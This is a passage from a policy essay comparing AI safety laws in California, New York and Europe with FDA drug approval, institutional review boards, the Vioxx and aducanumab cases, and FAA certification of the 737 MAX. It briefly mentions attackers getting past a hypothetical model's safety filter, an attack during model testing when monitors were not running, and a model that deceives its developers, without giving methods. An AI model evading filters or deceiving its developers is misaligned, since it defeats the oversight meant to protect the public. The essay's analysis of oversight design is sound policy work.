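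The report makes a good case for the law as a first step, but its recommendations suggest that the state still relies far more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. It says California must build its capacity to evaluate models, ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that can fully automate AI research. The state also has to settle how detailed a framework must be, which would help in disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. Some of the report's contributors have since gone to work for Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives incident reports. Those jobs may give them an unusually good understanding of the law, but they also reflect how few experts in this field are independent of the organizations involved.

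The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation takes a harder line in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), arguing that "mere transparency is insufficient" when companies themselves say their models may help people make biological weapons. The Hugging Face attack strengthens its case, because the law did not guarantee even transparency about the attack.

### New York's RAISE Act

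New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's, but it gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a safety incident and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers.

The version of New York's bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban before she signed the bill. Under the ban, the company would still have judged the risk first, and the state would have had to prove afterwards that it was unreasonable.

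### The decision on 1 June

All these laws let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable, which tests to run and when to release. On 1 June, Heron's developer could publish its report for California, send another to the AI Office and put the model on sale the same morning. Nobody in California would have had to check the false claim that the filter stopped 990 of 1,000 harmful prompts, and publishing it would not violate SB 53 if staff had honestly and reasonably believed it.

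In Europe, officials might read the report in June, ask for access in July and find in August that attackers get past the filter 80 times in 1,000. They could then demand that the company fix the filter or withdraw Heron. Checking after release avoids the queues that David Sacks fears, and the prospect of a large fine gives the company a good reason to fix the filter before anyone asks. But by then people would have been using Heron for two months or more.

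A late order still has some value if the model runs on the company's own servers, as Fable did, because the company can switch it off. If the company had published Heron's weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, a recall would not recover copies that others had already downloaded.

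## Medicines: company trials, review boards and the FDA's approval

American drug law bars a company from selling a new medicine until the FDA approves it, whereas the AI laws of Europe, California and New York let a developer sell a model before any official has checked it. The drug company still designs and pays for the trials and produces most of the evidence. Two committees involved in those trials resemble an AI company's safety board. An institutional review board must approve a trial before it starts, and a data monitoring committee follows the results and can recommend stopping it.

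### The path of a new drug

A company with a promising arthritis drug first tests it in the laboratory and on animals. It then sends the FDA the results and a plan for testing the drug on people. The company may begin the trial if the FDA doesn't object within 30 days and an institutional review board has approved the plan. At this stage the company doesn't need the FDA's explicit approval, though the agency can halt the trial later.

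Trials normally have three phases. In phase 1, doctors give the drug to 20 to 80 people, mainly to find out what dose they can tolerate. In phase 2, they give it to up to a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to several thousand patients. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter phase 1 reaches the market, and companies drop most of the others themselves.

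The company then applies to sell the drug. FDA statisticians receive the results for each patient and can redo the company's analysis, and inspectors visit factories and trial sites. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the agency takes 60 days to check that the application is complete. It then aims to decide 90% of applications within ten months, or within six if the drug could be a major advance. If the agency misses a deadline, the drug stays off the market. Under the 1938 law, an application was eventually approved automatically if the FDA did not respond, but Congress ended that in 1962.

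Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA fees in return for faster reviews. The fees now cover about two-thirds of the cost of the agency's work on human drugs, and the fee for a full application is more than $4 million. This arrangement is safer than the one in Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors, because a drug company cannot choose its reviewers and pays the same whether they approve or refuse. But the agency negotiates its deadlines with the industry every five years, before Congress renews the fees. The current agreement expires in September 2027, and RAPS's *This Week at FDA* considers how November's midterm elections might affect the renewal.

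The FDA can consult an advisory committee of outside experts on difficult decisions. The committee usually meets in public and votes, but the FDA does not have to follow its advice. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) studied these votes from 2008 to 2015 and found that the FDA went against the committee's recommendation 22% of the time. In three-quarters of those cases, the agency was stricter than the committee.

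When the FDA refuses a drug, it sends the company a letter with its reasons. For decades these letters were secret, and the public relied on the company's account. Lurie and colleagues (2015) compared 61 letters with what the companies had announced. Seven letters mentioned a higher death rate among patients who took the drug, but only one of the matching announcements did. The FDA began publishing the letters in 2025.

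Even a large trial misses rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, or 1,000 cases among a million users. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* reports that about 4% of new drugs eventually leave the market because of serious harms that trials did not detect, and estimates that doctors and patients fail to report more than 90% of serious reactions. Since 2007 the FDA has been able to order further studies and new warnings after approval.

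### A review board that managers cannot overrule

Institutional review boards protect people who take part in research. Many belong to a hospital or university, while others are commercial firms that review trials for a fee. Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require each board to have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist, and someone with no personal or close family connection to the institution. On a five-member board, the other four could all work there. Members cannot review a project in which they have a conflicting interest.

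Research can go ahead only if a majority of the review board members present approve it. The board must review each study at least once a year and can suspend one that causes unexpected serious harm. Managers may block research that the board has approved, but they "may not approve the research if it has not been approved" by the board.

No AI company's safety board has a legal right like that. If the same rule applied to Heron, the imaginary model that can help people grow a dangerous virus, the chief executive could cancel a release that the board had accepted. But the company could not release Heron if the board had rejected it or had not finished its review by 1 June.

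The law also makes review boards answer to the FDA. Boards must keep minutes that record votes and the reasons for demanding changes, and FDA inspectors can read and copy the minutes. The agency can bar a failing board from approving new studies, disqualify it, or refuse to consider data from trials it reviewed. A drug trial needs a board's approval, but the FDA decides separately whether the trial may begin and whether the drug may be sold.

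A review board weighs the risks to a trial's participants against the benefits to them and the value of the knowledge gained. Under the regulations, it should not consider the long-range effects of applying that knowledge. A board limited in this way could ask whether Heron's testers were safe, but not whether a stranger might later use Heron to make a weapon. An AI company that gave its own board the same powers would have to give it a much broader task.

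### The fictitious device

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested commercial review boards by inventing a medical device company. Its investigators forged a doctor's licence, wrote a plan for testing a device that surgeons would leave inside women after an operation, and sent the plan to three boards (Kutz, 2009, *Human Subjects Research*).

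Two of the boards asked such detailed questions that the investigators gave up. An employee of one later called the plan "junk", and a member of the other called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board." The third board approved the plan by seven votes to none and described the device in its minutes as "probably very safe." The main change it requested was a consent form that someone with a fifth-grade education could read.

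The investigators had falsely told this board that the FDA had already cleared the device. A search of the agency's public database would have exposed the lie, but nobody on the board looked. The members had not seen the animal studies mentioned in the plan either. Seven people voted on a summary without checking the facts behind it, and Heron's board might do the same with a forty-page summary from management.

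Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* identifies the board as Coast IRB and reports that the FDA found several violations there. Coast said in CenterWatch's *IRB Uncovers Congressional 'Sting' Operation* that it discovered the fraud on 6 March 2009 and reported it, as the law required. By then it had already approved the study. Coast closed that spring.

The GAO also set up a fake review board, which used a mailbox as its office and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it plans for a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others enquired. BioWorld reported that Representative Bart Stupak raised the possibility of "IRB shopping" at a congressional hearing, in which researchers pick the board that approves studies fastest and most cheaply.

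One approval out of three shows that boards working under the same rules can reach opposite conclusions, and that a company free to choose among them can look for the most lenient. It can't be used to estimate how often boards fail, partly because the investigators chose boards with light paperwork. The GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found that commercial boards' share of reviews of new drug research rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021.

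### Committees that see the results first

In most large drug trials, neither the doctors nor the patients know who is taking the new drug, because their expectations could distort the results. The company normally doesn't know either. A data monitoring committee is therefore responsible for noticing if the drug is killing people. Its members, mostly doctors and statisticians from outside the company, periodically see the results for each treatment group and recommend whether to continue, change or stop the trial.

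The committee sees the most important evidence before management does, an advantage that AI safety boards lack. Heron's equivalent would be an outside team that ran the filter tests and sent the results to the board before any manager saw them. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will get something similar from Transluce's unredacted findings, but only on the subjects the assessment covers.

FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) explains that the law requires a company to have a data monitoring committee only for emergency research in which patients cannot give consent. The document, a draft of non-binding advice, "strongly recommends" a committee when patients risk death or serious illness. It says the company sets up the committee, but the members should be independent of the company.

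| | Institutional review board | Data monitoring committee |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets it up | A hospital, a university or a commercial firm | The company running the trial |
| When the law requires one | For nearly all drug trials on people | For emergency research without consent |
| Outside members | At least one | All members, under FDA guidance |
| What members see | The plan, the consent form and reports of harm | Results so far for each treatment group |
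| Power over the trial | Can refuse or suspend it | Can recommend that the company stop it |

Psaty and Kronmal studied trials of Merck's painkiller Vioxx in patients with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems. They concluded that a monitoring committee would probably have stopped one trial early because of deaths among patients taking the drug, but that trial had no committee. In remarks quoted by Medical Xpress (2008), they add that the FDA depends on the company and the committee to alert it to harm during a trial. A regulator that makes the final decision on sales can still rely heavily on a company's committee for early warnings.

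### Vioxx and the VIGOR trial

Another Vioxx trial, VIGOR, did have a monitoring committee. Merck began the trial in 1999 to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach than an older painkiller, naproxen. About 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis took part. By 1 November that year, 79 patients on Vioxx had suffered serious heart problems or died, compared with 41 on naproxen. The committee met again in December and let the trial continue.

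The committee's members later said they could not tell whether Vioxx was harming hearts or naproxen was protecting them. The trial had no placebo group, so its data could not show which was true. But experts NPR interviewed in 2006 thought, in retrospect, that the committee should have stopped the trial. Curt Furberg of Wake Forest University said there was no good evidence that naproxen protected the heart.

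NPR's investigation also raised doubts about the committee's independence. *Allegations of Conflicts of Interest* (2006), a post on the blog Health Care Renewal, quotes much of the investigation. The chairman, Michael Weinblatt, and his wife owned $73,000 of Merck stock when he took the job. A Merck employee attended every meeting, including the private deliberations, and wrote the minutes. Merck's lawyer denied that her presence had stifled discussion.

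The committee asked Merck to analyse the heart problems as soon as possible. Merck wanted to wait. When Weinblatt insisted, it proposed counting only the cases reported up to a month before the trial ended, and he agreed. As a result, Merck's article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* left out three of the 20 heart attacks among Vioxx patients.

On 6 March 2000, eleven days before the trial ended, Weinblatt signed a contract to advise Merck on Vioxx and related drugs for $5,000 a day over 12 days. Krumholz, Ross and colleagues gave the date and terms in their reply to letters about their 2007 paper, *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* Weinblatt said that the committee had finished its work by then and that he had always used his independent medical judgement. Nobody has shown that the stock or the contract changed his decision, but a rule against both would have kept the question from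 arising, with very little burden on Merck.

Merck's lawyer, Ted Mayer, said the committee's "highly-qualified" rheumatologists, gastroenterologists and biostatistician suited a study of stomach problems in arthritis patients. He also pointed out that the critics had worked for people suing Merck. But his list contains no cardiologist, and the drug turned out to harm the heart. Merck had chosen experts for the question it wanted the trial to answer. AI companies could make the same mistake if they filled a board with cybersecurity experts and the danger turned out to be a model that deceives its developers.

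The FDA received more complete data than the journal's readers did. Merck gave it the trial's findings in June 2000 and presented the heart attacks missing from the journal article at a public advisory meeting in February 2001. But Vioxx had been on sale since 1999, and its label did not change until April 2002, partly because the FDA then had to negotiate warnings that it can now order. Mount Sinai's *Trial Data Conclude That Cardiovascular Risks Associated with Vioxx* reports that pooled results from Merck's trials gave strong grounds for concern by December 2000. Graham and colleagues (2005) estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

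A different monitoring committee, overseeing a trial of whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon, helped end the sales. In September 2004 it recommended stopping the trial because patients on Vioxx had significantly more heart problems, and Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September (Nissen, 2006, *ADAPT*). Like the committee in VIGOR, this one could only advise, but its evidence was much harder to dismiss because the trial compared Vioxx with a placebo, so nobody could attribute the difference to naproxen.

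### Aducanumab and the advisers' vote

The FDA has also approved a drug that its outside experts had rejected. In March 2019 the drug maker Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, because an early analysis predicted they would fail. In later data, patients on a high dose in one trial had declined somewhat more slowly than those on a placebo, but the other trial still showed no benefit.

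In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that aducanumab worked. Ten members said no and one was uncertain. The agency's statistical reviewers were also unconvinced. The FDA still approved the drug on 7 June 2021, based on a different argument. Aducanumab cleared clumps of a protein called amyloid from the brain, and officials considered this reasonably likely to help patients. They had not asked the committee to vote on that argument.

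Three committee members resigned, and one of them, Aaron Kesselheim, called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history." Congressional investigators later found that FDA staff had worked unusually closely with Biogen, and they described the process as "rife with irregularities." Biogen first charged $56,000 a year for the drug. Medicare largely refused to pay for it outside clinical trials, and the company abandoned it in 2024.

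The FDA's argument about amyloid has some support. Lecanemab, a later drug that also removes amyloid, slowed patients' decline by about a quarter in a large trial. But that result came after the aducanumab decision, and it does not show that aducanumab worked.

The FDA overruled its advisers much as Axon's chief executive overruled his ethics board. But the FDA's committee had voted in public and anyone could read the agency's analysis, so Medicare, doctors and Congress could see the disagreement and act on it. If OpenAI's committee had similar doubts about a release but gave in, outsiders might never know.

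### What delay costs

The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) made the classic case that drug regulation does more harm than good. He studied the 1962 law that required companies to prove a drug was effective as well as safe. About 40 new drugs a year reached the American market in the decade before the law, and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman calculated from the earlier trend that introductions would have stayed near the old level without the law. He found little sign that it had kept out an unusual number of useless drugs, and estimated that its net cost to patients was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on their medicines.

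Critics replied that scientists may also have used up the easier discoveries, and that doctors and companies had become more cautious after thalidomide. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) therefore compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. So regulation probably explains part of the American decline, but much of it would have happened anyway.

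A review of older medicines also weakens Peltzman's claim that the market was already removing useless drugs. After 1962 the FDA had experts assess more than 3,400 products that it had approved for safety alone. It eventually judged over 1,000 of them ineffective.

Delay can also prevent a disaster, as it did with thalidomide. From September 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly restarted the 60-day review period by telling the manufacturer that its application was incomplete. She was still waiting for better evidence when doctors in Europe linked the drug to birth defects. About 10,000 children were affected worldwide, but only 17 or so in the United States, where the company had given out samples for testing.

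Later research studied the effects of fees introduced in 1992, which paid for more reviewers and cut waiting times. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that getting drugs to patients sooner had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Even when they attributed all the harm from drugs later withdrawn as unsafe to faster review, they estimated a loss of about 56,000 years. This is good evidence that the earlier delays led to deaths. But the gain came from hiring staff to do the same review faster, so it does not support abolishing the review.

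Deadlines may also have led the FDA to rush some approvals. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times more likely to be withdrawn for safety reasons than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed some of the data. If the pattern is real, an AI agency would need enough reviewers to meet its deadlines without rushing.

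How much caution makes sense depends on the illness. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the best standard of proof by weighing the harm of approving a useless drug against that of rejecting a good one. The FDA's usual standard accepts about a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass a trial. For advanced pancreatic cancer, which kills nearly everyone who has it, they calculated that the best standard would accept a 27.9% chance. For some milder diseases, they found the usual standard too lenient.

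By the same reasoning, an AI agency would set a strict standard for Heron if the model mainly offered convenience, because an outbreak would kill people who had never used it. A model that found security flaws before criminals did would face a more lenient standard. The agency would have to estimate the harm from releasing a model and the harm from withholding it, with much less data than drug regulators have.

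### The FDA in 2026

The law gives the FDA's leaders little protection, although defenders of approval regimes often rely on the agency's reputation for independence. The commissioner has no fixed term and works under the health secretary, currently Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Marty Makary resigned as commissioner in May 2026. President Trump nominated Heidi Overton in August, then withdrew her name in November just before a key Senate vote (Lupkin, 2026, *After the White House pulls its nominee to lead the FDA*).

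Kyle Diamantas, who had been acting commissioner since May, also resigned, effective 4 December (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). Kennedy replaced him with one of his own advisers, Sara Brenner, a former FDA official (Scripps News, 2026, *RFK Jr. adviser Sara Brenner named acting FDA commissioner*). Some analysts now expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*). An acting commissioner can run the agency without Senate confirmation.

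The FDA is also short of staff. It had more than 1,000 open jobs in November, after layoffs and early retirements the year before. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, reports that drug developers are finding it harder to deal with the agency. A lawyer who advises companies told her the shortages were unlikely to end soon.

In June 2025 the FDA announced vouchers for drugs that served national priorities, promising a decision within one or two months, much faster than usual. Several companies received vouchers as part of agreements with the White House to lower their prices. Patients may well benefit from cheaper drugs and quicker decisions. But how soon a company's drugs are reviewed could then depend on its relations with the president. Critics saw the same danger in the government's handling of Anthropic and OpenAI.

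In September 2025, the FDA's head of drug review at the time said he wanted to stop convening outside panels on individual drugs because they took so much work. Without such panels, the public would have found it harder to see what was wrong with the aducanumab decision.

These troubles do not show that reviewers have started approving unsafe medicines, and the law still bars companies from selling unapproved drugs. But an agency with acting leaders and too few staff would find it harder to resist political pressure to approve a drug.

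### "An FDA for AI?"

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, wrote a history of the FDA and co-wrote the study of its deadlines. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a minimum amount of experimentation on the product, combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. They argue that simply copying this system would work badly for frontier AI, for four reasons.

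- The product is hard to define. A pill stays the same after approval, whereas a developer can retrain Heron, connect it to new tools or change its filter.
- Nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the possible harms. A drug trial measures how often patients have heart attacks, but no comparable trial could measure how often a model starts a catastrophe.
- The risks can spread. A drug mostly harms the person who takes it, while a virus made with Heron's help could infect anyone.
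- Many parties share the work. One company may train a model, another adapt it and a third sell it, so an agency has to decide who needs the licence.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of government approval for AI. They think governments could overcome some of these problems by learning from lighter forms of AI regulation and from better testing methods. Their argument is mainly about when to introduce approval and how to design it. Company boards face the same four problems.

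The FDA already has a partial answer to the first problem. Drug makers need its approval before they make major changes to how they manufacture a drug, but can report minor ones afterwards. For medical devices that use AI, the agency can approve a plan of future changes in advance, including how the maker will test each one. Heron's licence could similarly let the company adjust the filter as long as successful attacks stayed below 20 in 1,000, but require a new review before the company gave the model access to laboratory equipment. This would work less well if the company released the weights, since anyone could then alter the model.

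Better testing would help less with rare catastrophes. If 1,000,000 test prompts produced no catastrophe, the rate could still be about three in a million, and a popular model answers far more prompts than that every day. An agency would have to count failures and also judge arguments about why a disaster was unlikely. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are an early attempt to judge such arguments.

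Since 2024, the debate has moved both towards alternatives to the FDA model and towards firmer demands for prior approval. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration might soon agree on a body modelled on FINRA, the brokers' regulator, rather than the FDA. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called in October for an approval system like the FDA's (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*).

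On 4 December the Future of Life Institute published a proposal for a federal law, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*. The act would require independent safety testing before dangerous AI systems "are used or deployed" and would ban the most dangerous ones outright. The word "used" could bring internal deployment under the law.

The FDA first checks a drug before the company tests it on people, years before any sale. An AI agency that copied only the FDA's final approval would have missed the attack on Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was testing its models. If the agency also copied the first check, a developer would have to describe a risky test in advance, get consent from a review board that managers could not overrule, and give officials 30 days to object. Officials could then have asked OpenAI why its monitors would not be running.

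## Aircraft: certification, delegation to Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new American airliner. Unlike the FDA, which uses its own reviewers to judge the evidence that drug companies submit, the FAA delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. Boeing employees did most of this work for the 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in March 2017. Within about two years, two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people.

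### Three certificates and a separate investigator

An airliner needs three kinds of approval. The manufacturer earns a type certificate for the design by showing, through analysis and tests, that the aircraft meets the safety rules. A production certificate covers the factory and its system for making every aircraft match the approved design. Each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the design and is safe to fly.

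A company that updates an existing aircraft can apply for an amended type certificate, and the FAA then looks mainly at what has changed. The MAX was the twelfth new version of a design that the agency first approved in 1967. Boeing persuaded the FAA that it would be impractical and too expensive to give the MAX a modern crew alerting system, which helps pilots decide which of several warnings to deal with first.

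When an aircraft crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates, rather than the FAA. Because the NTSB does not approve aircraft, it has no earlier decision to defend and can criticise the FAA as freely as the manufacturer. It publishes its findings and recommends changes, which the FAA must answer but may reject. After a crash abroad, local investigators take the lead and the NTSB helps if the aircraft is American. The NTSB's independence has limits, since President Trump dismissed its vice chairman in 2025, before the vice chairman's term ended. No comparable agency investigates AI accidents. OpenAI's own safety committee, for example, is overseeing the company's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack.

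### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

Federal law has allowed delegation for more than 50 years. The FAA has a small staff, and the engineers who design an aircraft usually know it best. During the MAX project, the Boeing employees who acted for the agency were called authorised representatives. One might study the test results for a landing gear part and find, on the FAA's behalf, that the part met the rules. Boeing paid these representatives, as AI companies pay their internal auditors, but the representatives' findings counted towards a government approval.

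*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives the fullest account of how delegation worked on the MAX. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before approval, it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA office that supervised Boeing had about 45 employees, including 24 engineers. Boeing had about 1,500 authorised representatives, more than 60 for each of those engineers.

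A rule change had also distanced the representatives from the FAA. The agency had previously appointed individual engineers, who each dealt regularly with a contact there. Under a programme the FAA created in 2005, Boeing appointed and managed the representatives itself, and its managers and advisers passed information between them and the FAA's specialists. The specialists had fewer questions to answer, but they also heard fewer concerns.

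Boeing surveyed its representatives in 2016, at the height of the work on the MAX. Of those who replied, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% were concerned about what would happen if they reported it. Two senior managers of the MAX programme told the House committee that they knew of the survey but did not regard undue pressure as a significant problem.

FAA employees felt pressure from industry too. In a later survey of the agency's safety staff, 56% of respondents in the certification service thought outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff replied, so the survey may overstate the discontent. Even so, it suggests that an agency could not solve the problem just by having its own employees make every finding.

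From 2010 to 2018, while the FAA relied heavily on delegation, American airlines flew roughly 10 million flights a year and had one passenger death from an accident. That strong record makes it hard to argue that company employees can never do certification work honestly. It can't prove that delegation was safe, because pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and others also contributed to it.

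### How the flight-control software changed

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots. The software relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, although the aircraft had two.

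In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic." FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. At least four authorised representatives learned of the test, but the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes, calling it new might have "a greater certification and training impact." An authorised representative agreed to the plan. Boeing later told the committee that the meeting had only decided to keep using the name MCAS, but Boeing's own record shows that the name was for internal use.

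Boeing had a financial reason to avoid extra pilot training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

MCAS became much more powerful late in the project. It had originally worked only at high speed, in manoeuvres that airline pilots rarely make. In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a version that also worked at low speed and could move the stabiliser about 2.5 degrees at a time, up from about 0.6. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the agency agreed. The officials who agreed did not know about the more powerful version. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval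 and the request.

Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, was one of the managers who approved the change. He told the committee he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds to respond. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if the software failed.

Three FAA offices needed to know about the change, but only one did.

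| FAA office | Its job on the MAX | When it learned of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Managing pilot training requirements | After the first crash |
| Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office | Supervising Boeing's delegated work | After the first crash |
| Aircraft Certification Office in Seattle | Taking part in test flights | Before approval |

The Seattle office's staff did not tell their colleagues. Delegation cannot explain that failure, because everyone involved worked for the FAA.

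After a test flight in June 2016, an authorised representative raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor readings. Boeing's test pilots and other colleagues discounted these concerns. Boeing found no real violation of a requirement and made minor adjustments. The representative did not report the concerns to the FAA.

The representative had no specific duty to report the concerns, and the House committee acknowledged that in some of the cases it documented, people who stayed silent had not broken FAA rules. The same gap could appear with the imaginary model Heron. A delegated engineer might truthfully certify that the company had run every required test on Heron's filter while knowing of a way past the filter that no required test covered.

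### Two crashes and the grounding

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times as the pilots tried to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA sent instructions for handling the problem but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

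Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 after another false sensor reading, killing all 157 people on board. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March. The American grounding lasted 20 months (Shepardson, 2021). By the time of the second crash, the FAA knew what MCAS could do and had the legal power to stop the flights, so ignorance cannot explain why it waited.

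The committee's Democratic staff wrote the House report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan," according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But an investigation under the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee also severely criticised the FAA. It concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced the agency's tests of pilots' reaction times while the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could return to service.

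Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. The Transportation Department's inspector general also found that, although Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, limits in the FAA's guidance and procedures led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS (CAPA's *US DoT finds weaknesses in US FAA certification and delegation processes* (2021)). The weakness in the process is more worrying for anyone designing an approval regime, because a government can punish a company that breaks the rules, but weak rules can lead to disaster even when companies follow them.

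### What Boeing's directors had not asked

Shareholders sued Boeing's directors on the company's behalf in Delaware, where Boeing is incorporated. They argued that the directors had harmed the company by failing to oversee safety. Under Delaware law, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a way of learning about the company's central risks, and must not ignore serious warnings. Shareholders rarely win such cases, because they have to show bad faith, not just poor judgement.

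On 7 September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery let most of the case against Boeing's directors go ahead and dismissed the claims against its officers. Her ruling in *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) was on whether the allegations were strong enough to proceed, so she had to accept them as true at that stage.

The shareholders alleged that before the Lion Air crash, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and the directors did not discuss it regularly. They also alleged that managers reported on safety when they chose to and mostly passed on good news. After the crash, the shareholders said, the board put off its own investigation until regulators had finished theirs. If so, the directors were waiting for the FAA, which had relied on Boeing's employees to check the aircraft.

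The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. Because of the settlement, no court decided whether the allegations were true.

The case still gives directors a reason to take safety seriously. *Boeing* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021) explains that the case is one of several recent rulings that independent directors may be personally liable for failing to oversee a company's core risks. OpenAI and Anthropic are also Delaware companies, so their directors could face similar claims. But a board can largely meet this duty by creating a committee and receiving regular reports, even if the reports are poor. The duty also protects the company and its shareholders rather than the people its products might harm.

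### A safety committee and a missing door plug

Boeing's board had created an Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019, two years before the ruling. Its first chairman was Edmund Giambastiani, a retired admiral who had trained on nuclear submarines, and its other initial members included Lynn Good, head of the electricity company Duke Energy (Military Aerospace). They had relevant experience of dangerous technology, but the board chose them from its existing directors. Boeing (2019) also announced a new safety organisation that would report directly to the committee and to senior management.

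Boeing's *Aerospace Safety Committee Charter* (2021) required the committee to have at least three independent directors and covered design, manufacture and production. The committee's role was to assist the board in its oversight, and it had no duty to approve each aircraft before delivery.

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening for an emergency exit that the airline didn't need. None of the 177 people on board died, partly because nobody was sitting in the seats next to the hole. The NTSB found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug for rivet repairs and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place. Boeing had no record of the removal. In 2025 the NTSB blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers,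 and found that ineffective FAA oversight had contributed.

An FAA inspector, not a Boeing employee, had issued that aircraft's airworthiness certificate, because the FAA had taken over certificates for individual MAX aircraft in 2019. The bolts were missing behind a cabin wall, where an inspector looking at a finished aircraft would not notice. Taking the work back from company employees removed a conflict of interest but did not let the inspector see what had happened on the factory floor.

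The safety committee, by then more than four years old, had not made sure that Boeing recorded such work properly. It had experienced directors, a broad remit and a safety organisation reporting to it, yet Boeing still sent out an aircraft with four bolts missing. One accident doesn't show that the committee was useless, because it may have prevented others by having managers fix problems that outsiders can't see.

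### The expert panel of February 2024

A panel of outside experts was already studying Boeing's safety culture when the door plug came off. Congress had ordered the study in 2020 because of the MAX crashes. The panel issued 27 findings and 53 recommendations on 26 February 2024.

The panel found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Constant changes to safety procedures and training had confused staff, and employees who acted for the FAA questioned whether they could raise problems without retaliation (Koenig, 2024). Boeing had reorganised the management of these employees to protect them from interference. The panel thought this was an improvement, but noted that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoffs.

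The findings help explain why a committee of directors might miss trouble in a factory. Its members meet occasionally and hear mainly from senior managers, who were out of touch with the workforce. The committee could have run its own anonymous survey or sent someone to interview mechanics. AI safety boards could do the same with the engineers who build a model's safeguards.

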